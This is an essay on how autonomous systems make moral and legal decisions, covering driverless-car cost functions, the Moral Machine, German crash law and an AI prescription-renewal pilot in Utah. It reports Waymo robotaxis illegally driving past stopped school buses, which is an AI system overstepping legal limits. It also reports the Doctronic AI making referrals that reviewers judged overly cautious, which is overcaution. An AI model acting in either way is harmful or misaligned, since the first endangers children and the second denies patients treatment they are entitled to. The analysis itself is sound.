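# Moral and legal decisions made by autonomous systems, and the case for reasoning that people can inspect and contest

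## Autonomous systems, learned behaviour and written rules

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Much of what these machines do falls under rules that people already apply to one another, such as who goes first at a crossing, which patient gets a hospital bed, and when a lender may reject an applicant. If a person breaks one of these rules, others can ask why and judge the answer. For about two decades, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have been asking how something similar could work for machines, especially those whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions.

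Here, a machine "decides" when its own processing determines which of several possible actions happens, whether or not the machine is aware.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and definitions set different thresholds for it. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Matt Luckcuck distinguishes semi-autonomous robots, which plan and carry out a task together with a human operator, from fully autonomous ones, and adds that no single scale of levels is generally accepted. European Union law sets a low threshold. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has some autonomy if it can generate an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if that output is only a recommendation. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor would qualify, although it is not autonomous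 in the stricter sense because the doctor still has to act on the suggestion. The Commission also treats autonomy as separate from the technique a system uses and from its ability to keep learning after release; a car, for example, can drive itself with software that never changes after it leaves the factory.

A norm is a moral or legal rule about what someone must, may or must not do. (Psychologists use the word more widely. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) also includes rules about how close to stand to someone while talking.) Moral and legal norms overlap heavily, and theft breaks both kinds, but a moral norm doesn't need a statute or an official. According to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a norm is law because it comes from a source that the community's officials accept, such as a statute or a court ruling.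 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) treats his account as the basis of most present-day versions of legal positivism.

Moral and legal duties can differ. Most people who walked past a child drowning in a shallow ditch, and could pull the child out at no risk, would feel bound to help. Yet under the common law that the United States follows, a passer-by has no duty to do so, and the parents cannot sue over the refusal, according to a health-law text hosted by Louisiana State University. A robot that followed only American common law could therefore leave the child to drown. Many other countries do impose a duty to rescue, so the same robot would need different legal rules there, though the moral question would be the same everywhere.

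Legal philosophers have long disagreed about how separate law is from morality. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another," a line quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*. Legal positivism is the view that social facts settle what the law is, however good or bad the law may be. Ronald Dworkin rejected this view, arguing that finding out what the law requires means interpreting a community's legal practice, and that the best interpretation depends partly on how well it justifies the practice morally. If the strictest positivists are right, an engineer writing the law into a machine could in principle copy legal norms from their sources without taking any stand on morality, whereas on Dworkin's account the copying itself would involve moral judgement.

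### Two ways to decide at a crossing

Engineers build autonomous systems in two broad styles. A symbolic system uses explicit statements and rules that a person can read. A sub-symbolic system, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from learned numbers instead. Suppose each has to decide whether a car should stop at a pedestrian crossing where a woman is standing at the kerb.

The symbolic system starts from statements, such as that there is a person at the kerb, the kerb belongs to a crossing, and the car is forty metres away and moving at a certain speed. It also has rules. One might be that a vehicle must stop if someone is on the crossing or waiting to step onto it, and another that a vehicle which must stop begins to brake once the remaining distance gets close to its stopping distance. The program matches statements to rules and derives the conclusion "brake". Anyone who wants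 to know why the car braked can read the rule and the facts that triggered it, and an engineer who dislikes the rule can edit it. But the rules don't settle whether a person at the kerb who has her back to the road and is chatting with a friend is "waiting to step onto" the crossing. Somebody has to write a rule for that case, and for each new case the existing rules don't cover.

The neural network takes the camera image as a large grid of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights, to produce a number that sets the brakes. In supervised learning, one kind of training, engineers give the network recorded approaches to crossings, each paired with what a good driver did, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to the recorded behaviour. The network must then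 work at crossings that were not in the recordings. It may handle the chatting woman correctly, because the recordings will contain plenty of people with their backs to the road, and the weights can come to reflect the difference between them and people waiting to cross without anyone having defined "waiting". But no particular weight represents the rule that pedestrians have priority, so if the car fails to stop, an engineer who inspects the network will find no single line to correct.

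Luckcuck describes the trade-off similarly. Symbolic systems are relatively easy to inspect, but someone has to supply all the knowledge they need, and some problems are hard to express as logical statements. Sub-symbolic systems suit tasks where people cannot explain how they reach a decision, but these systems are much harder to inspect and verify.

Most real systems mix learned behaviour with written rules. In the crossing example, the symbolic program needed the statement "there is a person at the kerb", and the practical way to get that statement from a camera is with a learned system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines how Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, combines the two. The parts of its driving model pass learned numbers to each other, and engineers train them together. The model also produces what Waymo calls structured representations, such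 as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which other software can check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer on board then checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer isn't purely symbolic, since Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward.

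The chip maker NVIDIA also combines methods in the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system, meaning a single learned system that turns sensor data into driving commands, does the core driving, while a "classical" safety system runs in parallel. Some companies rely much more heavily on the end-to-end approach. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, called competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems a risk. Although Thirumalai was talking about rivals, the trend makes the question of readable rules more pressing, since such a system may contain none.

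Machine ethics, the study of how machines could follow moral norms, makes a related distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor called a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations into it, as with a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical information in a situation and work out from general principles what to do, including when the principles conflict.

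An explicit ethical agent does not have to be a symbolic system. Moor thought that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, and in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) he allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik argued in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018) that Moor's account is hard to apply, because classifying a machine requires examining its internal logic, and a regulator often can't do that with a complex learned system. They wanted a test that an outside observer could use.

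### The "Reasonable Machines" argument

*Reasonable Machines* (2020) starts from the same obstacle and draws a more ambitious conclusion. Christoph Benzmüller, a computer scientist, and Bertram Lomfeld, a legal scholar, presented it at a German conference on artificial intelligence when both were at the Freie Universität Berlin. The paper, subtitled "A Research Manifesto", sets out a programme of work and contains no experiments.

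The European Commission had recently proposed an "ecosystem of trust" for artificial intelligence. Benzmüller and Lomfeld argued that demands for transparency, accountability and governance would not be enough to create one, because people can observe the inputs and outputs of most modern systems but not how those systems reach decisions. They proposed that machines should learn to give and take reasons. A machine would justify its actions by reference to moral and legal norms, and people could criticise the justification.

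Benzmüller and Lomfeld sketch two ways to build this. The symbolic way puts a governor around the learned system, a separate component that checks its proposed actions against explicit norms before they are carried out. Regulating bodies would supply the norms in a formal language that a computer can process. Suppose the car at the crossing is about to drive on without stopping, and the learned system gives no reason. The governor searches the encoded traffic code for one, and perhaps finds that the woman has a red light and the car has priority. Others can then examine that justification. If the search finds nothing, the governor has grounds to intervene. The other way is to train a second neural network to produce reasons for the output of the first. Its workings would be just as hard to read. They accept this, and consider it "less of a problem" as long as its reasons fit the prescribed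 moral and legal standards coherently.

They also consider combining the two and training the original system on the reasons, so that what the machine does and what it can justify might gradually converge. They do not want to commit the machine to one moral theory. Its reasons could appeal to duties, consequences or good character, as people's reasons do.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld do not number their premises. Put in order, there are five.

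1. Autonomous systems decide moral and legal questions. Benzmüller and Lomfeld regard this as inevitable once such systems spread. Besides self-driving cars, their examples include weapons, help with triage in health care, predictive policing, support for legal judgements and credit scoring.

2. The processes by which these systems decide are largely hidden. The premise concerns modern sub-symbolic systems in particular. Because people cannot follow the process, they cannot easily step in and correct it either.

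3. Opening up those processes will not by itself make the systems accountable. Benzmüller and Lomfeld welcome research that interprets neural networks, and expect it to make the search for justifications easier. Their point is that some faults survive being understood. A network may have absorbed a bias from its data, or be vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has designed to fool it, and an explanation of the fault does not remove it. Removing it takes further engineering, which becomes harder still if the system keeps learning while in use.

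4. Reasons that fit public norms can carry accountability even when they come after the decision. The support for this is a comparison with human intuition, which on many psychological accounts moves people to act before they have worked out why. Benzmüller and Lomfeld hold that a moral or legal order can ignore a person's original motive if both the action and the reasons offered for it afterwards comply with its standards. They think the same can hold for a machine.

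5. Engineers can produce and check such reasons in practice. The manifesto divides this work into seven modules. They include an overall architecture, formal vocabularies of moral and legal concepts, ways to put the reasons into terms that people understand, and empirical studies, with self-driving cars as a representative case. Some of the reasoning software already existed in 2020, notably LogiKEy, a framework for writing ethical and legal theories in logic and testing them by computer.

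The conclusion is that designers should build machines that can state reasons of this kind and submit them for checking, whether or not anyone can read the underlying process. Someone who thinks a reason counts only if it actually caused the machine's action will reject the fourth premise, no matter how well the software works.

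## When a driving decision is a moral or legal decision

Benzmüller and Lomfeld's first premise is that autonomous systems make moral and legal decisions. Driving is a good test of this premise because driverless cars already carry passengers through ordinary traffic, and traffic law is unusually detailed. But a moving car makes many choices every second, and most of them look like plain engineering, so testing the premise requires a way to tell which ones are moral or legal.

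A machine makes a moral or legal decision when it selects among options that norms rank or forbid, whether or not the machine represents those norms. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off makes such a decision, because the law forbids passing. Norms can also rank lawful options. A car may pass a cyclist at the legal minimum distance or leave another half metre, and most people would think the wider gap more considerate. A car that picks one of two equally empty lanes makes no moral or legal decision, because no norm ranks one lane above the other.

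If "moral decision" means only that norms apply to a choice, a machine can make one without deserving blame. Even Moor's cash machine makes a moral decision in this sense, because norms prefer that it pay out the right amount, and it does. That sounds less odd when the phrase doesn't imply blame. Who is responsible for the choice is a separate question, and it may well be the company.

A stricter definition, which counted only machines that represent the norms they act on, would have a worse result, because the first cars it excluded would be those whose choices are hardest to examine. A car that runs on a single learned system might contain no readable rule about red lights. It would then never count as making a legal decision at a junction, even when it ran a red light, while a rule-based car would count as making one every time.

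### Where the decision sits

If the norms need not be inside the machine, something else has to determine which option it takes. In a driverless car, at least five things could do this.

Driving software can contain a written rule, such as an instruction to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. It can also contain a threshold. For example, it might treat a person at the kerb as about to cross once it puts the probability above 30 percent. Lowering that figure makes the car brake more often for people who were only chatting, while raising it makes the car fail to give way more often. Engineers who set the figure are therefore deciding how much inconvenience to passengers is acceptable for the sake of pedestrians.

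Many planning programs also use a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a score by adding up penalties for things like risk, delay and discomfort. The program then takes the path with the lowest total. Each penalty has a weight, which fixes how much it counts against the others. (These weights are few and have known meanings, unlike the learned weights inside a neural network.)

The remaining two, prediction models and training data, are easier to overlook. A prediction model forecasts what other road users will do, and the right action often depends on that forecast. Edging forward is courteous if the bus ahead is about to pull out but illegal if it is still loading children. Training data matters because a learned driving system copies its examples. If the people in the recordings tended to roll slowly through stop signs, the network can learn to do the same without any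 engineer approving it.

Gros, Kester, Martens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* that even a network that learns purely from examples needs a "goal function". They use this term for any mathematical criterion that scores how good an outcome is, including the measure of error that guides a network's training. Developers can also use explicit criteria to choose the examples, for instance by making sure the data covers school zones and crowded streets. They can test the finished car against such criteria too, for instance by counting how often it stops at crossings. Gros and colleagues worry most about systems whose developers leave the ethical goals unstated. Such a system may favour efficiency or convenience over safety, and the effect of bad examples is hard to remove after training, because the network has blended what it learned from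 them with everything else.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one number. A car has stopped behind a delivery van that blocks its lane. It can pass the van now, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone who steps out from behind it, or wait 20 seconds for the van to leave. The engineers have put the cost of such a collision at 1,000,000 points. The expected cost of passing is the probability multiplied by the cost:

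1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 points.

The penalty for waiting is the delay weight multiplied by the number of seconds. At a weight of 0.4 points per second, the penalty is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, which is less than the 10 points for passing, so the car waits. At 0.6, the penalty is 12 points, so the car passes. The decision changes at 0.5, where the two penalties are equal.

| Delay weight | Estimated chance of a collision | Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | The car |
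|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | waits |
| 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 12 | passes |
| 0.4 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 8 | passes |
| 0.6 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 12 | waits |

Setting a delay weight involves a moral judgement that anyone can work out from the numbers. At 0.4 points per second, a collision counts as much as 2.5 million seconds of waiting, or about 29 days. At 0.6, the figure is about 19 days. A city council debating how many days of other people's delay should count as equal to one injured pedestrian would clearly be discussing ethics. An engineer who changes the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 because passengers have complained about slow rides is answering the same question, perhaps without noticing.

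In the last two rows of the table, the weights are the same and only the forecast has changed. A new prediction model that halves the estimated chance of a collision makes the patient car pass. That may be an improvement if the new estimate is more accurate. But if it is wrong, the car takes a risk that its engineers would have rejected, and a review of the cost function would find nothing unusual.

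A threshold can override the whole calculation. Suppose the engineers forbid the car from taking any path with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a collision. The car then waits in all four rows, whatever the delay weight. This is safer, but if the van is parked for the afternoon, the car will wait all afternoon unless the engineers write an exception.

Legal prohibitions often work more like a fixed limit than like weights in a trade-off. A driver behind a school bus with its stop arm out may not pass it, even if the road looks clear and the children seem to be well away from the road. A car that trades the prohibition off against delay misapplies the law, even if its estimate of the risk is accurate.

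### Waymo and the school buses

Something close to this happened on American roads in 2025. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's robotaxis generally stopped, but some then drove on while the signals were still displayed.

*ODI Resume* (2025), the notice with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation, describes the case that drew national attention. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board reached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA inferred from that mileage and its discussions with the company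 that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect to the regulator. Waymo had built its driving software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is a sensible aim, and in most traffic it helps bus passengers. But when a car was already yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and should move on.

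The feature already existed, but according to Waymo, the errors began only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify the car as obstructing a school bus in encounters when the car should have stayed still.

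Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. Waymo says the corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals.

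That description concerns which of two norms comes first. One favours letting buses through, and the other forbids moving while children may be crossing. Any driving instructor could say that the second overrides the first at a school bus. Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the software held this ordering as a written rule, as weights in a cost function or as something learned, so the case can't show which of these was at fault. It does show that a change to prediction was enough to turn lawful behaviour into unlawful behaviour when the priority feature was already in place.

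The Waymo case also bears on a common objection to the first premise, that only engineers make moral decisions and the machine merely carries them out. This is fair for the priority feature, since people at Waymo decided that cars should keep out of the way of buses. But Waymo's account describes no decision that cars should drive past buses that were unloading children. The engineers learned of the pattern from the cars' behaviour and then wrote software to stop it. The car's action therefore involved a selection, beyond the engineers' choices, that no person had made. Waymo can still be responsible for the result, much as an employer can be responsible for the acts of an employee. The citations treated passing a bus as a violation without anyone having to establish what the software represented.

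The episode was a software defect, but calling it one doesn't leave morality out of it. The cars' movement was a defect because the law forbade it, and the same movement past a parked coach would have been good driving.

In the recall report, Waymo also accepted that driving past a stopped school bus might raise the chance of a collision compared with standing still, but noted that the sensors and the software for avoiding people kept working throughout. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Both points help in estimating how much harm the cars were likely to do, but neither changes the legal position, because the prohibition applies however carefully someone drives. Some of the encounters were also alarming. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*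 (2026) that the Austin school district recorded one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

It is still unclear whether the correction worked. In late November 2025, when the Austin district had counted 19 violations, an NHTSA official asked Waymo if it would stop operating while pupils were being picked up and dropped off, as the district wanted (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined and said that its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In one of the later cases, on 12 January 2026, a remote human assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals (NTSB, 2026, *Automated Driving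 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the remedy was fully installed, and that the agency wants to find out what caused them.

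Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the reply and adds that NHTSA's public filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. It also stresses that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead to a demand for another recall. Several explanations would fit the little that is public. The original fault may have survived in some situations, a different fault may have produced the same behaviour, or people may have given the cars bad advice, as on 12 January. Closer attention from school districts could also have revealed more cases. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue the ticket, and the months since March included a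 summer break with few school buses on the road.

The difficulty extends beyond school buses. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Hand signals are an awkward norm for a machine because the officer creates the obligation on the spot, and it can contradict the traffic light.

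### Crash dilemmas and the Moral Machine

None of these cases involved a choice about whom to kill. Yet for years people discussing the ethics of driverless cars had that choice in mind, largely because of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Iyad Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 2016 to 2020.

A visitor to the site saw a driverless car that could keep going or swerve, with each option killing a different group, and clicked on the outcome that seemed better. Scenarios came in sets of thirteen. One was entirely random, and the site drew the other twelve from about 26 million possible combinations, with two for each of six characteristics: sex, age, physical fitness, social status, species, and the number of lives at stake. The characters included pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The scenarios also varied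 in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving the preferred group required the car to swerve. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's choices separately from the others.

*What should AI see?* (2022) reports that over two million participants made more than 40 million decisions. Around the world, people generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, pedestrians over passengers, and people obeying the law over people breaking it.

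The strength of these preferences varied by region. The researchers grouped 130 countries by similarity and found three clusters. Participants in a mostly East Asian and Islamic cluster showed a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in Latin America and French-speaking countries had a stronger preference for saving women, the young, the fit and people of high status. Those in North America and much of Europe were more inclined to let the car stay on its course. People in poorer countries were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because enforcement there is looser. The participants were a very large group of volunteers who chose to visit the website, not a representative sample of each country's population.

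Critics have mostly objected to how the results are used, usually complaining that the dilemmas misdescribe driving. The dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the transportation researcher Goodall accepts that the trolley problem is a stark and simple illustration of an ethical choice by a car, but warns that it could marginalise the field if the public came to think it was the only one. Goodall proposes risk management as a better model and gives examples in which the car doesn't know whether there will be a crash at all. The delivery van above is an example of this type. The car faces small probabilities of harm rather than a choice between two certain deaths, and it has made its "decision" before anybody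 knows whether it mattered.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) objects more specifically to using dilemmas to test whether an algorithm decides well. LaCroix calls this a misapplication of philosophical thought experiments that overlooks what dilemmas are for, and warns that the consequences could be catastrophic. A philosopher typically changes one detail of a story to see whether people's judgement changes, and can learn something even if nobody agrees on the right answer. A software test, however, needs a right answer to compare the software's decisions with. Using the majority's answer treats a finding about what people think as a standard for what a car should do.

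That step is questionable even if the survey measured opinion perfectly. *What should AI see?* points out that a car that follows the majority could systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities. A car that follows regional opinion would apply different morals on either side of a border. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also treats the project as an attempt to program cars to suit a local culture, which presumes that the members of that culture are much alike. People also dispute whose opinion should count. The philosopher Jason Millar imagined a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child runs into its path, so that it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. He argued that the engineer or manufacturer should not make this choice for the passenger.

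The experimenters knew about many of these controversies. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* summarises their answer, which was that ethicists' traditional methods had often proved ineffective for practical problems of this kind. This is partly right, since philosophers have argued about the trolley problem for decades without settling it, and engineers still have to choose some setting. But the lack of an agreed theory doesn't make a popular vote a good substitute, and engineers can also get their standards from legislatures and courts.

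A better defence of the dilemmas is that even if driving is about risk, the risk has to fall on someone. A car overtaking a cyclist with a lorry coming the other way can move slightly further from the cyclist, which lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the risk to the car's own passengers. On any single trip the difference is tiny and probably nobody is hurt. But if a fleet drives millions of miles a week and consistently leaves less room, more cyclists will be injured. Deciding where the car sits in its lane therefore involves the same question as the Moral Machine's dilemmas, how much a passenger's safety counts against that of somebody outside, but spread across many small risks.

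This defence justifies the experiment's question better than its data. We can't work out how much clearance a car should give a cyclist from a participant's choice to save a passenger from certain death. Many of the characteristics in the experiment are also useless to a car, which can't see whether a pedestrian is an executive. LaCroix likewise accepts that dilemmas can have appropriate uses in machine ethics. One reasonable use would be to find out which distinctions the public cares about, so that engineers and legislators know which choices they will have to justify.

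### The German rule on unavoidable accidents

Germany has settled part of this question by law, and its rules conflict with several of the preferences that the Moral Machine recorded. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid damaging one of several things that the law protects, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car will endanger human lives whatever it does, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

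An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had recommended such a ban in 2017, naming age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples. The idea is consistent with earlier German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects to save other people.

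The German rule agrees with the survey that humans come before animals, but it forbids favouring the young, the fit or people of high status, however popular that may be. People who think machines should follow public opinion will object to this ban. Its defenders can reply that equal protection matters most when the majority would prefer to withdraw it. It is less clear whether a car may act to save the greater number of people. The Act does not address this, and the commission concluded that nobody may offset one victim against another, but that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

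Goodall's criticism also raises a problem for the German rule, because the ban applies when danger to life is unavoidable, whereas most risks in ordinary driving could be reduced by slowing down or giving up the trip. If a car leaves extra room for a child and very slightly raises the risk to an adult cyclist by doing so, it is hard to say whether it has "endangered" the adult in the sense of the Act or has simply driven with care. A strict reading would forbid some sensible caution, while a loose one would limit the ban to emergencies so rare that a car might never face one, and would barely restrict the weights used for everyday risks.

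The statute's two aims can also conflict. Older people tend to suffer worse injuries than younger people in a collision at the same speed. A planner that estimated injuries accurately, and had to hit one or the other, would therefore reduce harm by steering away from the older person. Its choice would depend on a personal characteristic, even though it assigned no value to age itself. To obey the ban, its engineers might have to withhold information that the planner could use to make the expected injuries less severe.

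## Decisions shared between people and machines in health care and teams

In hospitals, a machine's output usually takes effect when a person acts on it. A program rates a patient as urgent and a nurse moves the patient up the queue, or a chatbot suggests renewing a prescription and a doctor signs it. Because the person seems to be the one deciding, Benzmüller and Lomfeld's first premise, that autonomous systems decide moral and legal questions, looks weaker here than for driverless cars.

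Whether that is right depends on how people and machines split the work. A machine makes a recommendation when it proposes an action and a person who could choose otherwise makes the decision. People delegate a decision when they let the machine's output take effect without anyone approving the individual case. A decision is joint when the outcome depends on input from both, for instance when a machine prompts a person for a fact and acts on the answer. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a spectrum from advisory systems to fully delegated decisions. A product can move towards the delegated end without a software change if people stop checking its output.

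For this reason, a recommendation that people nearly always follow can amount to a decision, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether it does. Suppose doctors at two hospitals accept 97 percent of a triage program's recommendations. At the first, doctors examine each patient and form a view before looking at the screen, and they agree with the program because it is good. At the second, they approve whatever appears. An inspector could tell the hospitals apart by planting 100 wrong recommendations at each. If the careful doctors reject 90 and the others reject five, then the program is making the decisions at the second hospital, even though doctors sign the forms, because its processing determines what happens to almost every patient.

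### The human-in-the-loop argument

People often respond to worries about automated decisions by saying that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output before anything happens. They argue that this person can also refuse, so the decision belongs to that person, who can give reasons for it and take the blame if it goes wrong. If they are right, the machine makes no decisions that need to be justified.

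The argument, if it holds, would close what philosophers call the responsibility gap. According to Burton and colleagues, this gap arises when a manufacturer, operator or user does not meet the normal conditions for deserving moral blame for a system's decision. A person can help cause an outcome without having enough control over it to be blameworthy. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of an AI triage tool that wrongly rates an incoming patient as low priority, which leads to a preventable death. The engineers never met the patient, and the nurse may have had no reason to doubt the rating. Some philosophers think such cases are easier to resolve than they look, but putting a doctor in charge of every rating seems a simpler solution.

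Burton and colleagues distinguish this from a liability gap, in which injured people may go without compensation. A legislature could close the liability gap by making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. That would help the patient's family, but it wouldn't establish that anyone deserved blame.

How well a person in the loop closes the responsibility gap depends on how much control the person has. The usual standard is meaningful human control, a term from the debate about lethal autonomous weapons that has no agreed definition. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) discusses two versions. One, from a NATO research group, requires that people be able to make informed choices early enough to influence the system. An operator who has only half a second to react, or who can't predict what the system will do, doesn't meet this requirement.

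The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a different pair of conditions. The system must respond to people's moral reasons, which they call tracking. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or uses it and who has a proper moral understanding of what it does. Neither definition requires a person to approve each case, so a hospital could have meaningful control over a machine that acts alone. It could also lack that control even if an exhausted doctor signs every output.

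### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot, a task that American law reserves for licensed professionals. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. The pilot started with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). Mello adds that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract.

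Each prescription renewal is a decision about whether a patient may keep taking a drug without a doctor reconsidering it. A system can renew too readily and leave people on drugs that no longer suit them, or refuse too readily and interrupt their treatment. Doctronic emphasises interrupted treatment. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription.

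The eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) emphasised the opposite danger, that patients who get refills without a clinician's review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In a letter of 20 April, they wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and possible interactions with other drugs. They asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

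The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, citing the human-in-the-loop argument. A licensed physician reviews every refill decision in the pilot's first phase, so the department considered the programme to be already operating safely at the standard of care.

According to Doctronic's figures for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the remaining 9 percent, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. When the AI referred the patient to a doctor instead, reviewers agreed 69 percent of the time and called the referral overly cautious 31 percent of the time.

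These doctors evidently didn't approve everything put in front of them, so in its first phase the system seems to have been making genuine recommendations. But the evidence for this is thin. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged whether to renew from information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer could easily miss it too. According to a presentation by the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's judgement is good, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

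The department's argument also works only for the first phase. In the second, Doctronic plans to check a sample of 10 percent of cases. Suppose 1,000 patients then ask for renewals and the reported rates stay the same. The AI would recommend about 720 renewals, of which a reviewing doctor would have questioned about 65. With only one case in ten checked, about 58 of those 65 would go ahead unquestioned. Most of these are probably harmless, since the second doctor usually agreed with the AI. But neither doctor would have approved about 22 of the 720, and about 19 of those would not be checked.

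For patients outside the sample, the same software will make decisions instead of recommendations. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to this part of the plan, warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. Perrone (2026) reported that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

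Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found some of its refusals too cautious. Such tuning sets how many unsuitable renewals are worth accepting to prevent one interrupted treatment, much as the delay weight in a car's cost function sets how much risk is worth accepting to save time. While a doctor reviews every case, the doctor can overrule a decision that results from a bad setting. Once doctors stop reviewing every case, the people who tune the system will usually be the last to weigh this tradeoff before a patient gets the drug.

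### A wrong answer from a person in Austin

In one driving case, a person advised the machine. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a Waymo car with nobody inside was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has published a preliminary account of what followed.

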